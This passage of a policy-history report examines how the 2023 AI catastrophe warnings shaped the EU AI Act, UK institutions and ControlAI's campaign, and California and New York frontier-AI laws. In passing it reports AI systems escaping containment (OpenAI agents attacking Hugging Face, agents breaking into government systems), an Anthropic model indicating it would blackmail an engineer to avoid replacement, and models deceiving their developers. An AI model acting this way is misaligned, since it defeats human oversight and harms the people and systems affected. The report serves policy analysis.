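A leaked Parliament draft with a file name dated 14 April, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), has two provisions that seem to reflect the warnings. It required developers to ensure appropriate "corrigibility", a word AI safety researchers use for whether people can correct a system or switch it off without resistance. It also required a new AI Office to record "large training runs", defined as those needing computing power above "a very high threshold". The pause letter had called for tracking large pools of computing power.

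Meyer mentions neither feature in describing the March proposal. But Meyer was summarising another news report, so the March text may have included either one.

On 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter in a "call to action on very powerful AI" (European Parliament, 2023). The signatories included Tudorache, Benifei and negotiators from political groups ranging from the Greens to the conservatives. They disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements" but said they shared some of the letter's concerns and agreed with its "core message", which they took to be that powerful AI needed "significant political attention".

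This was a generous reading of a letter whose main demand was a pause. According to Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023), Parliament's negotiators were rejecting that demand. The twelve members instead promised rules tailored to "foundation models", Parliament's term for models such as GPT-4. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to convene a global summit on very powerful AI, and told companies to keep control of the AI they were building.

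The pause letter had little to do with the promise of new rules, since Tudorache and Benifei had proposed such rules a month earlier. The letter is more likely to have influenced the summit, because the summit was not part of the Act and its proposed agenda included the "control" of very powerful AI. However, the members said they were reconsidering their work because the public now had access to powerful AI, which was improving very fast. Fox News reported that Tudorache called the letter "unnecessarily alarmist" but "another signal" that politicians needed to pay attention. This suggests the letter reinforced a decision he had already made, though a legislator might also be reluctant to admit that a letter from outsiders had changed his mind.

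Researchers known for their work on present harms also wanted general-purpose models regulated. A group led by people from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and elsewhere published a brief arguing that the Act should not exempt the original developers of general-purpose AI. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 further signatories. The brief was out by 17 April 2023, when Motoring.co.za published *AI experts urge E.U. to tighten the reins on tools like ChatGPT*. Parliament would therefore have faced expert pressure to regulate these models even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

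Also on 17 April, Tudorache and Benifei proposed making developers disclose the copyrighted material they used in training. The proposal, which was unrelated to catastrophe, became a central part of the deal that the political groups reached ten days later. In the meantime, Parliament postponed a committee vote. Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) attributed the delay to ChatGPT, which had "brutally disrupted the debate". The committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7 (Wodecki, 2023, *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*). The extinction statement came out nineteen days later, too late to have affected that vote.

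### The threshold for systemic risk

The special category for the most capable models took shape in the final negotiations. On 28 November 2023, Spain, which then chaired the Council, proposed what it called "only very limited obligations" for general-purpose models, with some additions for those posing "systemic risk" (Council of the EU, 2023). France, Germany and Italy did not support Spain's approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. They preferred to rely on codes of conduct, and France and Germany had promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

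Despite this resistance, the next available draft was stricter for the most capable models. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), with a file name dated 6 December, added adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But it no longer required developers of ordinary general-purpose models to carry out standardised evaluations.

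| | 14 March 2023 | 14 April 2023 | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Outside audits | Evaluation with independent experts | Evaluation of all general-purpose models | Evaluation and adversarial testing of models with systemic risk |
| Computing threshold | None reported | "Very high", with no figure | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Wording on control | None reported | "Corrigibility" | – | "Unintended issues of control" |

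The threshold counts the arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform in training a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It would reach the December threshold in

10²⁵ / (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. Reaching the November threshold would take 290 days. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If so, the November threshold would have missed GPT-4, and the December threshold caught it.

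Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December, and the final Act kept the threshold of 10²⁵. A model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can argue for an exception. The Commission can also apply the same classification to models below the threshold. All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

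Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that anyone can download are exempt from some of the ordinary duties, unless the models pose systemic risk.

### Borrowed words

The December draft's recital on systemic risk mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models "making copies of themselves". Both phrases are also in recital 110 of the final Act. They sound like the public warnings about AI catastrophe, and the recital attributes them to "international approaches".

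The phrase about control comes word for word from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the British AI summit in November 2023. The phrase about copying matches a code of conduct agreed by the G7 group of rich democracies. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) dates that code to 30 October. Information Age called the G7 wording a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence. If the warnings helped bring about these two texts, they also indirectly contributed to the recital's wording.

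A recital creates no duty by itself, but it guides how officials and courts interpret the articles. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and recital 110 makes it hard for them to argue that loss of control isn't one. The same recital covers bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. It doesn't mention extinction, and the chain reaction it describes would affect "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community.

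Most of the Act's duties resemble ordinary product-safety law. Makers of machinery and medical devices also have to document their products, reduce foreseeable risks to health and safety, and follow technical standards. Legislators could have written nearly all of these duties without having heard of superintelligence.

The computing threshold is less typical of product-safety law, which does not usually depend on how much work went into making a product. It resembles proposals by people worried about catastrophe, including the Future of Life Institute's proposal that developers register large amounts of computing power. But a high threshold also spares smaller companies, which would appeal to governments protecting their own start-ups.

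### How much the warnings explain

The EU could act so quickly, and regulated general-purpose AI at all, because it already had a law in progress. The EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI models in the AI Act* (2024) still justified the rules partly by the needs of companies that build on the models, much as the French draft had in May 2022. That is a better reason to require documentation than to create a special category for the most capable models.

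ChatGPT's popularity explains why Parliament decided to regulate the models directly. It may also explain the special category for the largest models, since legislators had just seen one model spread worldwide.

The documents therefore support at least a modest effect from the warnings. The pause letter gave twelve legislators another reason to pay attention to rules they were already writing, and probably encouraged their call for a summit. Some wording in a recital came from the wider debate about catastrophe. On this minimal reading, the Act would have imposed nearly the same duties without the warnings.

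The warnings may have had more effect than this, especially in December 2023, when France, Germany and Italy might have got rid of the binding duties. According to Finyear's *EU lawmakers vote for tougher AI rules*, Benifei had already cited the danger in public, contrasting Europe's "concrete response" with technology companies "sounding the alarm over their own creations". Notes from the last negotiating session could settle whether the warnings had this effect if they showed someone citing loss of control when negotiators lowered the threshold to 10²⁵.

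The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) listed the EU's tougher draft among the events that followed the letter, but Tudorache and Benifei had begun toughening the draft before the letter came out.

### The code of practice and the 2026 delays

The Act leaves the details of the new duties to a code of practice. Developers can show that they are complying with the law by following the code or in another adequate way. The Commission published a first draft in November 2024 and the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*. The duties took effect three weeks later.

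The code gives loss of control a more practical role than the recital does. Signatories must always assess four risks for models with systemic risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. His role connects the warnings to company practice more directly than anything in the Act itself. But Bengio is also one of the world's most cited computer scientists, and the Commission might well have chosen him even if he had signed neither.

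The code gave less weight to risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In March 2025, seven members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested in a letter that assessing such risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary" in the third draft, as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. This fits the distraction hypothesis, but the members instead feared that the EU was giving in to American technology companies and the Trump administration (Meyer, 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). Benifei, the letter's first signatory, told Fortune (2025) that there was "pressure coming from the United States" and that it would be "very naive" to think concessions could satisfy it.

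In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. It moved the deadlines for many high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028 and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal did not raise the "outdated compute threshold" for systemic risk (Euronews, 2025).

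The rules for the most capable models have therefore held up better than the rules for high-risk uses, which mostly concern present harms. Fear of catastrophe is one possible reason. Another is that only a few companies, most of them American, train models above the threshold, while the delay for high-risk uses helps businesses all over Europe.

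## The United Kingdom's safety institute and the campaign for binding law

Unlike the European Union, Britain had no AI law in progress when the public warnings came in 2023. Its government responded with money, an international summit and a research institute, but chose not to legislate. Since late 2024, the campaign group ControlAI has been pushing for a law by briefing politicians, usually one at a time, about the risk of extinction from AI.

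### What came before the extinction statement

The government's announcements in 2023 make it possible to date each decision against the extinction statement of 30 May.

| Date in 2023 | Decision | Days from the extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Government announces a taskforce on foundation models | −78 |
| 24 April | Taskforce receives an initial £100 million | −36 |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | −6 |
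| 7 June | Government announces a global summit on AI safety | +8 |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce | +19 |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute | +149 |
| 1 November | Summit opens at Bletchley Park | +155 |

The extinction statement can't have led to the £100 million, and the taskforce predates even the pause letter of 22 March. The taskforce's original purpose was largely industrial. In April, ministers presented it as a way for Britain to "build and adopt" safe AI, including in public services, and compared it with the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines. ChatGPT's success is enough to explain that industrial purpose.

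After the meeting on 24 May, Downing Street said that Sunak and the executives had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Six days later, the same three executives signed the extinction statement. Private talks with the companies, rather than the public warning, could therefore plausibly explain what Sunak did next, though the executives' message was much the same in both.

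Britain announced the summit eight days after the statement. That is very little time to think of an international summit and win American support for it, so officials were probably already discussing the idea before the statement came out. Members of the European Parliament had called for a similar summit in April.

Hogarth's appointment has a clearer connection to a public warning. In mid-April, Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the *Financial Times* that companies were racing towards "God-like AI" and that governments should slow them down. Two months later, the government put him in charge of its taskforce. He had other qualifications, having co-written a widely read annual report on AI and invested in several AI companies, including Anthropic. But a government interested only in promoting the industry is unlikely to have picked someone who had just called for governments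 to slow it down.

By September, under Hogarth, the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was hiring researchers to test the most capable models for dangers. In a speech in October, Sunak announced that its work would continue in a permanent institute. He also quoted the extinction statement and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

The quotation is weak evidence by itself, because a speechwriter could have added it after Sunak had decided. The change in the taskforce's work is better evidence. Britain would probably have set up an AI taskforce in response to ChatGPT even without the warnings, but that taskforce would more likely have spent its money on British models and AI for hospitals than on finding out whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

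### From safety to security

At Bletchley, several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. The institute has depended on this kind of voluntary cooperation ever since. It is not a regulator, and a company that disagrees with its findings can release a model anyway.

In February 2025 the Labour government, elected the previous summer, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The new name was easier to defend in Washington, but the institute kept working on the dangers that had alarmed Hogarth. In 2026 it was helping to plan the government's response to AI agents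 that act beyond their instructions.

The institute has "more than 100 technical specialists", according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI. In 2025 its website listed a budget of £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million. For comparison, one count put AI safety grants across the whole field in 2024 at $111 million. Some of the institute's work, such as research on fraud, falls outside AI safety as most funders define it. Even so, the institute is one of the largest additions to the field since 2023. The warnings did much to shape its purpose, though not to secure the original £100 million.

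### ControlAI's briefings

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim but did not include a bill to achieve it.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, used this promise to recruit politicians. It asks them to sign a four-sentence statement, given in full in its *Campaign Statement*. Signatories first state that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called preventing extinction from AI a global priority. They then contrast useful specialised AI with superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to deliver "its promise" of binding regulation.

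The campaign therefore drew on the warnings of 2023. The opening sentence of the campaign's own statement borrows the wording of the extinction statement, and little-known lobbyists could point to the people who had signed that statement. García Martínez, who led many of ControlAI's briefings, kept the word "extinction" in. MPs and their staff who saw early versions had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word, García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

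By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories, according to an assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Westminster accounted for 93, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for the other 32. The British campaign had about three staff, who had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a briefing.

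That conversion rate is impressive, but it doesn't measure a briefing's effect on the average politician, because politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. ControlAI could have measured the effect much better by choosing at random whom to invite first and comparing them with politicians still waiting for an invitation.

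Meetings also can't account for all the signatures. Even if all 160 had been first meetings with uncommitted politicians, a rate of 48.5% would yield only about 78 signatories, so at least about 45 others must have signed by another route. lgonza attributes between five and ten signatures to emails from constituents. García Martínez says that once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing colleagues and growth sped up.

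The published totals don't show this acceleration continuing. Andrea (2026) counted more than 110 British supporters by January 2026 in ControlAI's impact report. A rise from 110 to 125 by early May means about five new signatures a month, compared with an average of nearly eight over the whole campaign. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125", although OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The most willing politicians may have signed early, or ControlAI may have turned its attention to legislation and to other countries.

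García Martínez also attributes politicians' interest to sexualised deepfakes, which had made some of them doubt that existing law was adequate, and to AI's visible advances in daily life. Both would have raised interest in AI regulation even without ControlAI, though perhaps not interest in superintelligence.

### The comparison with Zero Hour

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient in recent political history. They recommended that donors give it more money. They are members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclosed all this and invited criticism. Their figures came largely from ControlAI itself, however, and an evaluator with no ties to it might have drawn a less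 enthusiastic conclusion from the same figures.

They considered Zero Hour the closest match. This small organisation has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020, and in about five and a half years it won over 192 MPs and 54 peers. The headline comparison is

125 / 16 × 12 ≈ 94 signatories a year for ControlAI, and

246 / 5.5 ≈ 45 a year for Zero Hour.

But ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour shrinks under stricter counting. ControlAI's total includes members of the devolved legislatures, while all of Zero Hour's supporters sit at Westminster. The start date is also uncertain. lgonza counts from December 2024, while García Martínez says that briefings began in September 2024 and became systematic in November.

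| How ControlAI's signatories are counted | ControlAI, per year | Zero Hour, per year |
|---|---|---|
| All legislatures, from December 2024 | 94 | 45 |
| All legislatures, from September 2024 | 75 | 45 |
| Westminster only, from December 2024 | 70 | 45 |
| Westminster only, from September 2024 | 56 | 45 |

Even the last row probably overstates ControlAI's relative success. It compares the first sixteen months of ControlAI's campaign with Zero Hour's average over more than five years, and campaigns tend to sign up the most willing people first. Zero Hour's total after its first sixteen months would be a fairer comparison.

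The evidence that ControlAI's campaign was efficient is weaker than the evidence that it was fast. lgonza estimates that Zero Hour had one or two people working on Parliament, which means it gained 22 to 45 parliamentary supporters a year per person. ControlAI gained 31 per person on the most generous count and 19 on the strictest. Zero Hour could also ask about 75,000 registered supporters to press their MPs, so its figures overstate how productive its parliamentary staff were. Neither calculation includes spending, so neither shows how cost-effective the campaigns were.

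To compare with ControlAI, lgonza and the co-author picked a variety of campaigns, all well known and fairly successful, so the standard is high. But several of them measured something quite different, such as pledges from voters or local councillors. Two of the comparable campaigns were faster than ControlAI in at least one respect. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, won the support of 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI signed up roughly 46 in sixteen months, or 35 a year. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law, averaged 118 signatures a year, although it asked MPs only to sign an Early Day Motion, a parliamentary petition that commits them to very little.

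lgonza's answer is that those causes were already popular and superintelligence was not. That is a good point, and it makes ControlAI's total more remarkable. Still, the assessment exaggerates when it rates the issue's novelty as "very high". By December 2024, Britain had hosted a world summit on the dangers of advanced AI, a prime minister had quoted the extinction statement, and the governing party had promised the regulation that ControlAI was asking for.

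### Debates, an amendment and a bill

Backbench MPs risk little by signing, and their signatures don't commit them to the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. The Big Ask, a campaign for a climate bill, got further. The government included the bill in its programme eighteen months after the campaign's launch, and the bill became law two years after that. Because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, its adoption of the bill mattered more than another hundred signatures would have.

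ControlAI's backbench supporters have raised superintelligence in Parliament through debates and a proposed amendment. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised it in two debates, one of them about an international moratorium. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group proposed an amendment, NC12, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect services such as energy and health. Sobel, a ControlAI signatory, drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. It would also have required the minister to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

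Sobel also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by large fines or imprisonment, restrict the work leading up to it, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such private members' bills, which MPs introduce without the government, very rarely become law. They usually lack parliamentary time and government support.

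The cyber bill had better prospects. The King's Speech of May 2026 carried it over to the new session of Parliament, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reported that peers were calling in early September for emergency powers such as a "kill switch". Narayan said in the October statement that the government was considering how the bill could better protect against "loss of control risks". A week later, ministers proposed an amendment of their own.

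Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with consultation and further regulations to follow. Smith (2026), a critic, reads it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saying it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. If an energy company or data centre relies on a model, its developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill.

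The government's amendment is the closest that the subject of ControlAI's campaign has come to British law, and it was made to the same bill that Sobel had tried to amend in March. The campaign may have influenced the government, but the bill was also the obvious one to use, because it already dealt with cyberattacks and was still before Parliament. Narayan justified the new measures by the growing ability of AI agents to act on their own, which OpenAI's escaped agent had demonstrated that summer. The government's amendment also lacks the shutdown power at the centre of NC12. The case for the campaign's influence would be much stronger if an official had cited Sobel's amendment as the starting point in a minute or an email.

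### What became of the promised law

By late 2026 Labour had not kept its promise of a law for the most powerful models. The government formally dropped the idea in December, after an autumn in which its position was unclear. In mid-September a spokesperson said nobody should assume the existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

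In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and listed ten gaps. For example, the law gives no right of access to models, does not make incident reporting compulsory and provides no power to halt a dangerous system. ControlAI lists one of the committee's eleven members, Chris Bloore, as a supporter. But the committee's urgency came from recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered government systems, which would have alarmed its members even without a campaign.

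Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law on 6 December, saying it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty, and feared that Britain would lose access to the best models if it acted alone. On the same programme as Reynolds, Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, called for a pause in AI training. The week before, the head of MI6 had called for testing before release to become normal. The warnings had never come from so close to the centre of the British state, but they did not change Reynolds's position.

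Industry lobbying is one possible reason. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 ministerial meetings on AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, in which industry far outnumbered everyone else. ControlAI had about one. The technology department held 314 of the meetings, nearly five a week, with 8.7 voices from industry for each voice from outside it. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while all non-industry groups combined had 28. These figures don't fit together perfectly, because 28 non-industry meetings at that ratio would imply about 244 with industry, leaving about 40 of the 314 unexplained.

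The imbalance is real, but it partly reflects strategy, since ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and the companies on ministers. Published records of meetings also don't show what the companies asked for. Many of the meetings may have been about data centres, jobs or government contracts, which ministers who want investment would discuss even if nobody were lobbying against a safety law.

The institute's early access to American models has become an argument against legislation. Officials fear that a new regulator could end that access, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin cites. The committee sees the institute's dependence on voluntary access as a reason to legislate, because companies can withdraw it whenever they like. Narayan's statement to Parliament gives the committee some support. He said the government had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government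 "to retain access", even though Britain had no such law at the time.

Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites, offers some evidence of how companies would respond to a British law. It found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. The EU's figure is higher, as Reynolds would expect, but by only four percentage points, and data protection or competition law could account for some of that. Release delays are also a poor guide to whether companies would keep giving government testers early access, since a company could end that access and still sell to British customers.

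## California and New York: frontier AI laws and what they cite

While Britain put off its promised law, California and New York passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Both states produced many documents about their laws, and some quote the pause letter and the extinction statement. Those quotations don't by themselves show that the warnings led to the laws.

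A citation can show where an idea came from, but it can also lend authority to a decision already made. One test is whether any of the law's operative provisions, such as a threshold or a duty, comes from the cited source. It also matters who cited it. Legislators vote on a bill's findings, the statements at the start that explain its purpose. Committee staff write their analyses after the bill exists, so a letter quoted only in an analysis may not have influenced the drafting.

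### The 2018 resolution

In August 2018, California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines from a 2017 effort led by the Future of Life Institute. The legislature's resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reproduces them in full. One principle calls for planning against AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and another calls for superintelligence to benefit all humanity.

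Kevin Kiley, the Assembly member who proposed the resolution, told Techwire that the principles had the support of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple. But in the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), he stressed the benefit to California's "competitive edge".

More than 60 Assembly members co-authored the resolution, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the Senate passed it unanimously. Broad support is easier to win for a measure that requires nothing of anyone, and the institute acknowledged that the principles were not enforceable. The resolution was still useful in 2024, when staff could cite it as something California had already agreed to.

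### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against mass-casualty disasters. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help write it. SB 1047 had three: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, which was mainly worried about a few companies dominating the market.

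The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April 2024 hearing, quotes the pause letter at length and the extinction statement in full. It also includes endorsements of the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. When Chamber of Progress, an industry group, called the dangers "imagined", staff replied that leading scientists and company heads had publicly said otherwise. The warnings therefore helped the argument by making the bill harder to dismiss as science fiction.

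Most of the bill's operative provisions came from other sources. It took its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and its testing duties resembled promises that seven AI companies had made at the White House. It does not include the pause letter's main demand, a halt to training. The findings in the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), warn of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and of AI used for cyberattacks, but they do not mention extinction or either letter.

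Comparing SB 1047 with California's other AI bills that year gives better evidence of the warnings' influence. Legislators were considering dozens of AI bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than a dozen on specific, known risks in a single month. ChatGPT's success and AI progress can explain why there were so many, but they don't explain as well why SB 1047 concerned mass casualties from models that nobody had yet trained. The Center for AI Safety's sponsorship explains that much better. Without people already worried about catastrophe, California would probably not have had SB 1047, though it is harder to say whether the bill needed their public letters as well as their lobbying.

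### Would it have harmed research and open models?

Opponents said that SB 1047 would freeze innovation. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to rule out dangerous abilities before training a model, but could not test for them until they had trained it. Committee staff answered that this misread the bill, and that a developer who could not rule out these abilities could still train the model with safeguards.

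The final version covered new models only if they took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. University researchers were nowhere near this. Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 of the specialised chips used for AI, according to a *Washington Post* article that the committee staff quoted. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (an assumed speed), the group would reach the threshold in

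10²⁶ / (68 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.7 × 10⁹ seconds,

or well over a century. The claim that the bill would have put heavy duties directly on academics or small start-ups was therefore wrong, at least for the models of 2024.

The complaint about open models was stronger. In the April version, a developer who could not rule out dangerous abilities had to be able to shut down every copy of a model, including modified copies on other people's computers. Nobody can do that after publishing a model for anyone to download. Wiener's final version applied the requirement only to copies the developer controlled, which removed the most serious obstacle.

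The bill still required a developer's safety plan to account for other people modifying the model, for instance by removing its safeguards. It also barred release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or its derivatives would cause or materially enable a disaster. A company can watch for misuse and cut off customers if it keeps its model on its own servers, but it cannot take back a model it has published. Meta or another large company might therefore have decided not to publish its best models. That would have hurt academics who depended on free models, even though the bill put no duty on them.

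The bill tried to limit this effect. It excluded harm from information that ordinary people could already find, and it would have made anyone who retrained a model responsible for the new version if the retraining cost more than $10 million and exceeded a computing threshold. The bill would most likely have hurt a handful of very large open models, though nobody can check because it never took effect. If one of those models really could have helped someone make a weapon, the bill was meant to keep it from the public.

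### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

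Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The Chamber of Commerce and two other industry groups objected to the focus on large developers because small companies can build risky models too. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller models may need a law in the future. It seems that size was probably never Newsom's decisive objection and that he could accept SB 53 because it required much less of developers, though he may have changed his mind about size.

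### What was left in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by three academics and policy experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to recommend a policy. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reported that Wiener said he was "closely monitoring" the group's work when he introduced SB 53. The group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener's bill adopted several of its recommendations on transparency and incident reporting.

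The signed law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cite the group's report but not the 2023 letters. They do name "loss of control" as a possible catastrophic risk, alongside hacking and biological attacks. The closest phrase in SB 1047's findings was about AI "not properly subject to human controls".

Committee staff had also changed the evidence they cited. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives the extinction statement one sentence, at the end of a discussion of experiments. In one, researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. In another, an Anthropic model that was told it would be replaced indicated that it would blackmail the engineer responsible. In April 2024, staff had relied much more on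 the fears of eminent people. By September 2025 they could cite the behaviour of actual models, which suggests that AI progress was replacing the warnings as a reason to legislate.

The table compares the two Californian bills with the RAISE Act, New York's bill, as its legislature passed it in June 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophe | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and crimes by AI, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 or more deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
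| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million |

All three definitions also require AI to have contributed in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a weapon or by acting without human supervision. None requires anything close to extinction. A legislator who thought superintelligence was fantasy could still vote for any of these bills. That probably made them easier to pass, and it also means that a vote for one is poor evidence that a legislator believed the warnings.

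SB 53 mainly makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. It dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's attorney general seek fines (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company large enough to face it. SB 1047 would have allowed a $10 million fine for a first offence over a model that cost $100 million to train, but only if the violation had done harm or threatened public safety. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for failing to publish a required document, even if nobody is hurt.

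Opponents also won changes while SB 53 was before the legislature. Wiener dropped compulsory audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million. The bill no longer protected contractors who blow the whistle or required companies to publish risk assessments for models they use only internally. Committee staff listed these changes and said their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". The documents contain no equally clear statement that a warning had an effect.

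He also narrowed the definition of some incidents to those that cause actual harm. Under this part of the reporting duty, the theft of a frontier model or a developer's loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's escaped agents, which compromised Hugging Face in 2026, would therefore not count as a loss of control unless they had physically hurt someone. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

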